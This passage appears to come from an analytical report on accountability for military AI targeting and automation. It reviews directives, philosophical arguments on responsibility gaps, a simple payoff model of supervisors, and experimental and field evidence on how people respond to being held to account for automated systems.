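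American practice has been inconsistent. A US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but charged none of them with a crime, on the grounds that they had not known it was a hospital. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, and the Pentagon punished no one. Crootof notes that officials called the Kunduz attack a "tragic incident" and the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake".

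Israel disciplined officers faster in April 2024, after its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza. Within days the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. It attributed the strike to misidentification and breaches of procedure, and did not mention Lavender, its AI targeting system.

Discipline of this kind can be fair. It lets a service remove someone whose judgement it no longer trusts, and a reprimand is much lighter than a prison sentence. But its low standard of proof also makes it the most likely way for a nominal supervisor to take the blame. Superiors can punish a broken rule, such as a missing verification, without asking whether anyone could have followed it at the required pace, which they may have set themselves. An officer facing a reprimand has no guarantee comparable to the defence that the law of command responsibility gives a powerless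 commander.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible standard that depends on the weapon, the target and the setting.

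US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but the directive has no rule for dividing the blame among them if something goes wrong.

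The 2023 directive appears to be still in force. Since December 2023, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of any change to it. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for faster adoption and for contracts allowing the military "any lawful use" of the AI it buys. Such contracts reduce suppliers' power to set their own limits, but the strategy did not rewrite the directive.

The larger problem is that the directive regulates weapons, not the software that recommends targets to people. A Tomahawk fired at coordinates that officers have selected is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, even if the officers took the coordinates from a computer and barely looked at them. Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, would not be one either, because a person approved each bombing. A strike can therefore satisfy the directive even if the person who approves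 it exercises almost no judgement.

Rules on verifying targets and protecting civilians matter more for a strike like Minab. Hegseth had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements before the strike on the school, according to an impeachment resolution that Representative Thomas Massie filed against him in September.

### Whether anyone deserves the blame

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the best-known argument that nobody may deserve the blame for what an autonomous weapon does. He starts from the claim that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asks who that could be when a weapon chooses its own targets in ways nobody can predict.

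The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, so it seems unfair to blame them for a choice they neither made nor foresaw. The commander's orders also determine less of what happens as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The machine itself cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an adult to control fully but is not mature enough to be held fully responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

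With Lavender and Maven, a person still approves each attack, so Sparrow's argument does not apply directly. But it explains why a 20-second approval is attractive to an institution. The approval puts a person's name on the record, which seems to close the responsibility gap even though that person contributed very little to the decision.

The philosopher Seumas Miller denies that autonomous weapons create such a gap. He argues that the people who design, authorise and deploy one share responsibility for what it does. Deploying a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is itself blameworthy. Sparrow's commander could foresee deaths of that kind, though not the particular one, and could have kept the weapon out of use.

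This is the stronger position when the commander knew about the danger and had a choice. It is weaker when testers assured the commander that the system was reliable, or when superiors ordered its use. The people who tested or imposed the system are then mostly responsible. The word "unpredictable" also needs to be used carefully, because artillery shells go astray too. Lavender's reported errors were individually unpredictable, but their overall frequency was known. The commanders who accepted that frequency are better described as choosing an acceptable level of harm than as losing control of a machine.

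Kate Devitt, who wrote *Bad, mad, and cooked*, thinks commanders can exercise control before a weapon is switched on. In the 2023 paper *Meaningful Human Command*, she proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before the system is used, a commander would specify what it may do, where and under what conditions, and would accept responsibility for it. A person who has studied a system for weeks and set its limits may well control it better than someone who has a few seconds to press a button.

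The air-defence cases support part of Devitt's proposal, since Patriot crews cannot approve each interception in a missile barrage. But limits set in advance can fail, as did the criteria that misclassified the Tornado and the standby arrangement that turned an order to get ready into a launch. In the Minab case, a system carefully restricted to verified military sites could still have accepted the school if the database listed the building as one. Devitt's proposal gives a commander real control only if the commander can test how the system behaves and find out how old its data are.

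Sparrow, Miller and Devitt all ask how to hold someone responsible. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) argues that much of the wider debate has narrowed the meaning of responsibility. Discussion of "responsible AI", she says, mostly concerns whether a system complies with the law of war and other legal requirements, but an action can be lawful without being ethical. She sees responsibility as a relationship in which people answer to those their actions affect and treat them as human beings rather than "datapoints". She wants militaries to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

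Her criticism applies well to Lavender, because people can debate whether 20 seconds satisfies a verification rule without asking whether an army should be producing tens of thousands of names to kill. But her question is mainly about which weapons and wars to choose, and answering it cannot settle who should be held responsible for a particular strike. Compliance also matters more than she allows. The rule that attackers must verify their targets exists to protect people such as the pupils in Minab, and an investigation into whether anyone followed it is the most likely way for their families to learn who approved the strike.

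## When a supervisor who expects blame will demand control, accept a nominal role or refuse

An officer who approves targets from a computer's list may know that investigators could later name whoever approved a bad one. The officer can demand the time and information to check each target, sign without checking and hope the targets are right, or try to avoid the job. Some writers on military automation think the prospect of blame makes commanders insist on real control, while others think it makes them avoid supervising automation at all.

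### Why blame might lead to control

The hopeful view appears in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an article from a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, West Point. Its authors, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, write that "no responsible commander wants a weapon system that he or she cannot control". They don't spell out why blame would produce this demand, but an argument to that effect needs five premises:

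1. Commanders expect blame if a system under their command fails.
2. They want to avoid it.
3. Real control would let them catch failures that a nominal supervisor would miss.
4. They can get real control if they insist on it.
5. Getting control costs them less than the blame it saves, and no cheaper protection works as well.

The US Navy's tradition of absolute responsibility supports the premise that commanders expect blame. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) wants to extend that tradition to AI. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Anyone who took that standard seriously would study a system before accepting responsibility for it. But Filler is describing what commanders ought to do. Filler also discusses the danger that fast systems will turn commanders into "liability-bearing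 bottlenecks", who are blamed for decisions they cannot in practice stop.

The premises about getting control are weaker. The captain of the USS John S. McCain expected to answer for everything aboard and distrusted his steering console, but he had no power to replace it. He used its backup mode instead, which made matters worse.

Control can also expose a supervisor to blame. Jensen and Sharp want states to penalise people who wrongly override a weapon that was working properly, unless the override was justifiable in the circumstances. A supervisor can avoid that risk by never intervening.

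### Why blame might lead to avoidance

The argument for avoidance also assumes that supervisors expect blame and dislike it. It adds three premises:

1. Some failures get through even when the supervisor has real control.
2. People blame someone who used a system that did harm more readily than someone who left it switched off when it could have prevented harm.
3. The supervisor can turn down the post, or leave the system off, at little personal cost.

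Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, applies this argument to autonomous weapons. He discusses officers who decline to use a weapon rather than those who decline a post, but the reasoning is similar. He compares them with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, which critics say approves drugs too slowly. The public blames the agency for approving a dangerous drug, but seldom for deaths that approving a drug would have prevented.

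Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller got the approval from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on holiday.

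In Chomanski's military version, an imaginary officer called Kay could save lives by deploying an autonomous weapon. A risk assessment clearly favours using it, but an ethics audit is still under way and normal practice is to wait. Kay waits because she would face harsh blame if she deployed the weapon and something went wrong, but none for waiting.

Chomanski acknowledges that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators, but he cites United Nations peacekeeping as evidence that soldiers too can be overcautious. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica while peacekeepers in a nearby base did not intervene. The UN later gave most missions permission to use lethal force to protect civilians, but missions have rarely used such force. Chomanski quotes the lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver, who give several reasons, including that peacekeepers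 "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

This shows that fear of blame can contribute to military inaction, but we can learn little from it about automation. The peacekeepers were deciding whether to fight, often with conflicting orders from the UN and their own governments. An officer who switches off an autonomous weapon may still have to fight with other weapons, and can be blamed for the outcome.

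### A small model

Both arguments can be right, because they make different assumptions about how much control costs and how easily a supervisor can say no. A small model shows how much turns on these assumptions. It is an illustration devised for this comparison, not a published result, and its numbers are arbitrary. It uses seven quantities:

- V is the value of the post to the supervisor, such as pay and prestige.
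- p is the chance that the system fails.
- a is the share of failures that the supervisor catches.
- b is the chance of blame for a failure that the supervisor does not catch.
- L is what the supervisor loses if blamed.
- K is the cost of getting real control, in money, effort or friction with superiors.
- R is the penalty for refusing the post.

A nominal role is worth V − p(1 − a)bL, the value of the post minus the supervisor's expected blame. Real control is worth the same expression with a higher a, minus K. Refusing is worth −R.

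Let V = 10, p = 0.2, b = 0.8, L = 100, K = 6 and R = 0. Suppose a nominal supervisor catches 10% of failures and one with real control catches 70%. The expected loss from blame in the nominal role is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 14.4, so the role is worth 10 − 14.4 = −4.4. Real control cuts the expected loss to 4.8, so that role is worth 10 − 4.8 − 6 = −0.8. Refusing is worth 0, so the supervisor refuses.

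Small changes in the supervisor's circumstances change the choice:

| Circumstances | Nominal role | Real control | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 6, R = 0 | −4.4 | −0.8 | 0 | Refuse |
| Control is cheaper: K = 3, R = 0 | −4.4 | 2.2 | 0 | Real control |
| Refusing is costly: K = 6, R = 5 | −4.4 | −0.8 | −5 | Real control |
| Refusing is costly and control is unavailable: R = 5 | −4.4 | None | −5 | Nominal role |
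| Protective paperwork is available: K = 6, R = 0 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | Nominal role with paperwork |

The penalty for refusing is the same in the third and fourth rows, but it leads a supervisor who can get control to do so, and one who cannot to accept a nominal role with negative value.

The last row adds paperwork, such as a form recording that the officer checked the system's confidence score. This subtracts 1 from the payoff and halves the chance of blame to 0.4, without catching any more failures. The nominal role is then worth 10 − 7.2 − 1 = 1.8, while combining the paperwork with real control would be worth only 0.6. Control is worth less because the paperwork has made blame less likely. Filler calls something similar the "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and procedural checks let leaders feel that a lethal decision was technically authorised rather than their own.

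Paperwork protects a supervisor only if investigators accept it. Filler points out that an audit trail can also provide evidence to hold a commander to account. If investigators asked what the officer had actually checked, b would return to 0.8 and the paperwork would be wasted effort.

### How much blame is enough?

Heavier blame makes real control more attractive relative to a nominal role, because control prevents more of the failures that lead to blame. But it also lowers the value of both, while the value of refusing stays the same. With K = 6 and R = 0, the supervisor prefers a nominal role when L is below 62.5, real control when L is between 62.5 and about 83, and refusal when L is above about 83. So each argument is correct for some values of L.

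With these catch rates and no penalty for refusing, that middle range exists only if K, the burden of control, is below about 6.7. If K is higher, a supervisor facing more blame goes straight from accepting a nominal role to refusing, and no amount of blame leads them to demand control. The limit is (V + R) multiplied by the share of the nominal supervisor's missed failures that real control would catch, here two-thirds. It doesn't depend on the chance of failure or the size of the penalty. An institution that wants its supervisors to have control therefore has to keep K below this limit, whatever penalty it sets.

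Treating nominal supervisors fairly removes one reason for them to ask for control. Suppose investigators recognise that these supervisors could have done little, and their chance of blame drops to 0.2 while that of supervisors with real control stays at 0.8. The nominal role is then worth 6.4, far more than the role with control. It would still be wrong to punish people for failures they could not have caught, so the pressure to provide control has to fall on those who could have done so, such as the commander who set a pace of 20 seconds per target or the officials who chose the console.

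### What the model leaves out

The model's supervisor cares only about personal gains and losses, but officers also have a sense of duty. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, writes that commanders are eager for technology that achieves their aims with little risk to their own troops. A commander might accept a nominal role and a serious risk of blame because the system would keep subordinates alive. Duty can also lead officers to refuse. Corn expects that some military leaders may be reluctant to field weapons that replace human judgement, even effective ones.

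Ambition also has mixed effects. An ambitious officer values the post more but has more to lose from a reprimand. Demanding control is also riskier for such an officer, because asking awkward questions about a system that superiors are proud of may harm their career.

Many supervisors cannot refuse. A sailor ordered to take the helm has to take it, because disobeying a lawful order is a crime. A commander who wants to avoid a risky supervisory job can often give it to somebody junior, who may then end up in the moral crumple zone instead. The commander has in effect refused the role, and the junior has had to accept it. In the model, these would be two separate decisions, although the first caused the second.

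A supervisor who has watched a system work for months may also misjudge the chance of failure as 2% rather than 20%. The supervisor would then value a nominal role at about 8.6 and real control at about 3.5, and so see no reason to ask for more control. The loss from blame would have to be more than six times as large to reverse that preference. Automation complacency therefore makes blame a weaker deterrent, as well as making supervisors less attentive. Supervisors can also overestimate how much control they have gained, as the McCain's captain did when he chose backup mode.

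Because of these gaps, the model can show which assumptions matter but cannot predict what officers will do. Predicting that would require evidence about how people behave when they expect to be held responsible for an automated system.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that militaries use an autonomous weapon only if people freely accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including things nobody could have predicted. They call this a "moral gambit". It is meant to close the responsibility gap by ensuring that somebody has agreed to answer for any harm.

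Their proposal covers the people who design, develop or deploy a weapon. Nobody may impose the gambit on them, and it may not simply come with a job. Taddeo and Blanchard also want institutions to support the people who take it. Militaries should buy systems that people can understand, assess how predictable they are, and make sure that decision-makers know the technology and the place where they will use it. Each use needs a justification, and there should be audits and a process for correcting mistakes.

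They limit the proposal to weapons used for non-lethal purposes, such as disabling equipment. They consider it impermissible for even a willing volunteer to take the gambit with a lethal weapon, because the volunteer would be risking other people's lives.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, had earlier suggested something similar without that limit. A person of high military or political rank would accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots did, in exchange for the prestige of the office. They do not endorse using such robots, but argue that if a state does use them, someone can still be to blame, contrary to what Sparrow feared.

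In the model, Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal raises the chance of blame to nearly 1, since the supervisor has agreed to it, and keeps the penalty for refusing at 0. With K = 6, real control is then worth −2 and a nominal role −8, so nobody should volunteer. But the proposal's institutional safeguards are also supposed to make control easier. If they reduced K to 3, control would be worth 1 and an informed volunteer would accept. The proposal therefore depends more on its audits and training than on accepting responsibility. If a military required the signature but neglected the safeguards, it would get either no volunteers or badly informed ones.

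### Whether militaries would enforce it

Chomanski doubts that militaries would hold people to such a promise. He imagines another officer, Jay, who makes the promise and whose weapon then unexpectedly does serious damage. If Jay faces no legal, professional or reputational consequences, his responsibility is missing something important, even if he and outsiders blame him.

His main example is the 2021 drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul. Two senior commanders found no grounds to penalise anyone, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted their recommendation. Chomanski attributes such outcomes to incentives. He cites a 2014 report by Amnesty International, which found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers reporting on themselves and that a defendant's commander could block a prosecution. Commanders had little reason to pursue a case that might expose their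 own mistakes. He also doubts that outsiders would make up for this, since voters and politicians know little about military operations and only about ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* gives a less cynical reason why blame may be rare. Investigations of combat often cannot pinpoint who was responsible. A low chance of blame favours the nominal role. If b is 0.2 for everyone, a nominal role is worth 6.4 and real control only 2.8. Officers would sign, use the weapon freely and not bother to learn how it works. Chomanski likewise expects lenient enforcement to lead to overuse.

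His claim about leniency fits the American record on strikes that kill foreign civilians better than it fits armed forces in general. The US Navy charged a captain with homicide after ten of its own sailors died, and Israel dismissed two officers within days of killing foreign aid workers. The chance of blame seems to depend partly on who dies and how much attention the deaths attract, which an officer can't know when accepting responsibility in advance.

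Chomanski's "moral bind" is that officers will use autonomous weapons too much if militaries do not enforce responsibility and too little if they do. Both dangers are real, but they are not the only possible outcomes. In the model, a moderate expected penalty leads the supervisor to seek control as long as control is not too burdensome. Chomanski does not claim that the bind is inescapable. He wants more research into how any system of responsibility affects both the use of weapons when they should stay off and the failure to use them when they would save lives.

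Blaming people for inaction too could reduce excessive caution. Filler argues that a commander who refuses a more precise AI system, and so accepts avoidable civilian deaths, is not innocent just because they abstained. This argument is persuasive when there is good evidence that the system is more precise and the commander can control it. Without such control, a penalty for refusing traps the supervisor, as in the fourth row of the table. Armed forces should therefore penalise refusal only when they have offered the supervisor real control.

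### Does consent make the blame fair?

Consent makes some difference. Champagne and Tonkens concede that blaming someone with no causal link to the harm resembles scapegoating, but argue that the practice can be fair if the person gives informed consent. A general who accepts a prestigious post knowing its risks has less reason to complain than Dakota Bordeaux, the young sailor at the McCain's helm, who lost pay and rank after filling in for a colleague.

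But the consent has to be free, and free consent is hard to secure in an armed force. Filler reports a similar objection to biological enhancement of soldiers, that hierarchies already compromise meaningful consent. In the model, a supervisor facing a penalty of 5 for refusing accepts a nominal role worth −4.4, so the signature is evidence only that refusing would have been worse. Taddeo and Blanchard formally rule out such pressure, but an officer may reasonably suspect that the next promotion will go to someone who signed.

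Consent also has to be informed, and the gambit covers outcomes that nobody can predict. That alone does not rule out consent, since patients agree to operations without knowing which complication, if any, they will suffer. But patients do know roughly what can go wrong and how often, and a supervisor would need comparable information about the weapon. A supervisor given only a general assurance that the system is reliable has consented to very little.

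Even free and informed consent cannot make every kind of blame fair. To blame someone morally is to say that they did something wrong. An officer who had good reason to use a weapon, took every sensible precaution and was unlucky has done nothing wrong, even if they agreed to take the blame. A reckless officer deserves blame with or without an agreement.

An agreement can create a duty to answer for the outcome. The officer would have to explain the decision, face the people harmed, help put things right and perhaps give up the post. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum et al., 2026) also treats the responsibility of people who oversee AI agents as answerability. It is reasonable to ask a volunteer to accept this duty, much as it is reasonable for the Navy to relieve a captain after a collision. Prison is different because a criminal conviction declares a person guilty, and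 signing an agreement does not make anyone guilty.

The signature could also protect everyone else. Once a named person has agreed to answer for a weapon, investigators have less reason to ask who designed it, approved its training course or set the pace of work. If only the supervisor signs, the agreement creates a moral crumple zone, even though the supervisor consented to it. Taddeo and Blanchard guard against this by asking designers and developers to accept responsibility too. That is the most useful part of their proposal, because those people can often make control easier for the supervisor.

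## What people do when they are held to account for automation

Researchers have tested whether accountability changes how people work with machines, but mostly on students and apparently not on military commanders. The best evidence about people with real careers at stake comes from a police force that had no automation to supervise. These studies give some support to each response possible under the model. Some people check the machine more carefully, some avoid risky work, and some follow the machine's suggestions because that is easiest to defend.

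### Checking more carefully

Much of the evidence that accountability makes people more vigilant goes back to Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA. In the 1990s they studied two mistakes people make with automated aids. One is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. The other is following a wrong instruction from the aid when better information is on the screen.

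In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured how often people make these mistakes when they are not held accountable. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Over eight trials they had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that prompted them, but it failed to report six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

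The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Skitka had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges were always right, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it reported about 81% of events when it reported 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people look for them. Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it.

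In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published a similar experiment that added accountability. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, but varied which aspect. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer mistakes. Those who had to justify their speed, or how well they kept the target centred, did not improve in this way. An officer whose superiors mainly count how many targets he or she approves in a day is closer to the students who had to justify their speed.

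Few researchers followed this up. In a 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. The other was Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In that study, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat task with an aid that helped them tell friend from enemy and was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable.

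Wilkins then had 40 people play a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their choices, and the rest believed nobody was collecting data. Three of the eleven measures differed between the groups, including how much people shared. But the groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the differences.

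Professional pilots reacted differently from Skitka's students. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment with pilots who flew airliners with computerised cockpits. Telling them that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

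Of the people in these experiments, the pilots most resemble a commander, because they had years of training and a licence to lose. The extra accountability may have had no effect because airline pilots, like Navy captains, are already highly accountable. If so, threatening commanders with more blame might not make them much more careful. The link between feeling accountable and double-checking is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined to do both.

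In a more recent experiment, reported in *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five out of ten job applicants using software that rated each one. The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each of two jobs. They told one group that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group felt more responsible than the control group (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale) but did not check the ratings more thoroughly.

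Another group, warned that similar systems made errors, did check more. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better applicants. With about 31 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of responsibility. Still, it suggests that people need to know there may be errors to find, as well as have a reason to check. Information about where a system fails is part of real control, and in this experiment the warning about errors increased checking more than a reminder of who would be responsible.

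Another common remedy is to add a second supervisor. Kupfer and colleagues describe an earlier flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to these mistakes as people working alone. This slightly supports Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car, though it hardly applies to a lapse as visible as Vasquez's.

These experiments support the idea that accountability can make a supervisor use existing control more fully, which would have helped Vasquez but not the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. None of them shows people demanding control, since participants could only look more closely at the instruments they already had.

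### Feeling responsible without having control

If people check more when they feel accountable, it matters whether a nominal role makes them feel accountable. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that computers that help people make decisions, particularly in the military, could weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested something close to this with a final sample of 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that flew itself until it ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The participant then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system ruled out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or only one. In the last video,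 every action led to a crash. The researchers then asked participants how responsible they felt.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and known less about the situation. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two made no significant difference.

The people with one action also made the best decisions, because the AI never ruled out the correct action in the first nine videos. They decided faster too. They could have rejected the remaining action, but did so only about 3% of the time. Their job was therefore to approve the machine's choice, like an officer approving names from a list, and they seem to have understood that their approval added little.

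If the pilots double-checked because they felt accountable, operators who have no real choice will lose that feeling and be less inclined to check. The blame may then fall on someone who had understandably stopped feeling responsible well before the accident.

The other result is more worrying. Two options were enough to restore the sense of responsibility, even though people with two options did no better than people with six. Faas and colleagues point out that designers might be tempted to add "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but give the supervisor no useful power. An institution could use these to make its supervisors feel responsible for failures they could not prevent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control. A supervisor under that illusion might accept blame without protest,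 which would make a moral crumple zone harder to notice.

The study is less clear about whether people shifted responsibility to the machine. According to its abstract, ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results include a significant difference in these ratings between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

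These participants were in a very different position from military commanders. Few are likely to have had experience with drones, the crashes were not real, and they faced no punishment. The researchers measured how responsible people felt after a crash, but not whether the prospect of blame changed what they did.

### Avoiding risky work

The best evidence for withdrawal comes from Los Angeles. In the late 1990s, a scandal over crimes by members of an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area led the city's police department to open an internal investigation into every complaint against an officer, starting in 1998. In November 2002, facing a large backlog, the department began to let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) uses these two changes to study how officers respond when oversight rises and then falls.

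The first change had serious consequences for officers. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, where Prendergast works, reports that complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, and 55 in 1998. Officers could not get a promotion or transfer until the investigation of a complaint ended, even if the complaint was unfounded. In 1999, investigations took almost nine months on average.

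Officers responded by staying in their cars instead of pursuing suspects, which they called "drive and wave". Prendergast compared their record with that of the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and did not make these changes.

| Measure | After oversight rose in 1998 | After oversight fell in late 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests per crime, city police | Fell 40% by 2002 | Returned to the 1998 level by 2006 |
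| Arrests per crime, city police, serious crimes only | Fell 29% | Recovered about half of the fall |
| Arrests for drug offences, city police | Fell 44% by 2001 | Recovered fully |
| Arrests per crime, sheriff's department | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

This pattern is hard to explain without a change in police behaviour. Arrest rates fell at 17 of the city's 18 police stations. They did not fall in this way at the sheriff's stations surrounded by the city police's territory, or among other agencies making arrests inside the city. The department did not publicise the second change, so a shift in public attitudes probably did not cause the recovery. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake, and nearly nine in ten said fear of discipline kept them from doing their jobs proactively.

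The stricter system had probably prevented some abuses as well as some good police work, because when oversight fell, use of force per crime rose by 35% and street stops rose by 70%. Homicides in the city rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 but did not change in the sheriff's areas. Prendergast infers that the withdrawal had some effect on homicide, but cautions that the two areas were already on different trends before the reform.

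Prendergast's model explains how oversight can deter officers who mean to behave properly. In simplified form, such an officer pursues a suspect if

g + v ≥ m × s

- g is what the officer gains from pursuing the suspect, minus the effort.
- v is the expected penalty for doing nothing, which depends on complaints from victims.
- s is the expected penalty for excessive force, which depends on complaints from suspects.
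- m is the chance that the encounter turns violent despite the officer's intentions, or that investigators wrongly conclude that it did.

Because m is above zero, even a well-behaved officer has reason to fear suspects' complaints, so raising s without raising v gives that officer a reason to drive past. Prendergast thinks the 1998 reform did roughly this. He recommends giving victims more influence, which would raise v. If v is greater than m × s, increasing all the penalties in the same proportion makes pursuing the suspect more attractive.

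This supports Chomanski's prediction that officers who face blame only for acting will act too little, and his and Filler's interest in holding commanders accountable for inaction. The police officers were professionals whose careers were at risk over several years, so the evidence is much stronger than a simulation in that respect. But they had no machine to supervise, and unlike many supervisors, they could often avoid acting without anyone knowing, for example by driving past a suspected drug deal. A commander deciding whether to switch on an autonomous weapon may have similar freedom, but a sailor ordered to take the helm does not.

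Most of these officers also stayed in the police but did less of the work that could get them into trouble, so counting only resignations would have missed most of the effect. To find out whether blame drives people away from automation, armed forces would need to look at how often officers use it as well as how many turn down jobs.

Retention figures can also mislead in the other direction. The US Air Force has struggled for years to keep enough drone pilots, but the shortage is not useful evidence about whether pilots leave to avoid responsibility for remote killing. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, held focus groups for a 2014 report, the pilots complained of problems such as understaffing, long hours and uncertain careers, which are good reasons to leave almost any job.

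### Google drops the handoff

A company can also refuse a supervisory role on behalf of the people who would have filled it. In 2012 Google lent some employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways but sometimes needed a person to take over. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew that a camera was recording them. Google later described one who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop. John Krafcik, who later led the project, renamed Waymo, said in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep.

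Google gave up on cars that hand control back to an ordinary driver. In 2014 it unveiled a prototype designed to work without a steering wheel or pedals, though it kept trained drivers in its test cars for years afterwards. Google gave safety as its reason, so this is not an example of fear of blame, but it does show the limits of accountability. The employees in its cars had promised to watch the road, knew that Google could see them, and risked their lives if they were wrong. Many supervisors in a simulator have much less reason to pay attention.

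The decision also meant that the company would have no driver to blame for a crash, since nobody in the car would have to take over. Uber and Tesla both kept a human supervisor, and prosecutors charged the supervisors after the crashes in Tempe and Gardena.

### Doing what the machine suggests

A supervisor who can neither get control nor refuse may settle for being able to defend each decision. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used automated systems. The three groups of workers responded quite differently.

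Six of the study's participants were doctors who used software that suggested diagnoses or marked possible problems on scans. They made the final decision, and overruling the software was a normal part of their work. Some wanted better information about the software's weaknesses. One radiologist wanted it to report when the quality of a scan might limit the software's performance. These requests are the study's closest example of people asking for more control because they will have to answer for the result.

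Five worked in banking, where software approved or refused loans and staff had to explain the decision to the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could not tell them why. Two branch managers thought bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters deserved different treatment, but the software gave them few ways to take these circumstances into account. These workers wanted control over the decisions but could not get it, so they went on explaining the software's decisions to customers.

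The remaining five had jobs in which software assigned work or recommended decisions. A recruiting director said that his team usually accepted the software's recommendation, and that if you disagreed, you had "to explain yourself to the team". Team members did not have to explain why they accepted it. A crew member at a chain said that someone came to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. The staff followed it for a while after each visit, then went back to arranging the work as they liked.

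The recruiting director's workplace is the most relevant example for military targeting because his colleagues were held accountable mainly for disagreeing with the machine. If an officer has to give reasons for rejecting a target but not for approving one, approving is safer for the officer. Jensen and Sharp's proposal to penalise unjustified overrides of a weapon could have this effect unless investigators examined unjustified approvals just as closely.

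Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the general problem of workers remaining accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has passed to an AI system. They argue that how an organisation arranges authority explains what its workers need. That is plausible, but each arrangement in their sample came from a different field, so its effects are hard to separate from those of professional culture. Doctors might insist on their own judgement wherever they worked. The workers were also describing their own behaviour, and most of them risked nothing worse than an angry customer or an awkward meeting. Their accounts help explain how routine approval can develop, but they can't be used to estimate how common it would be among officers.

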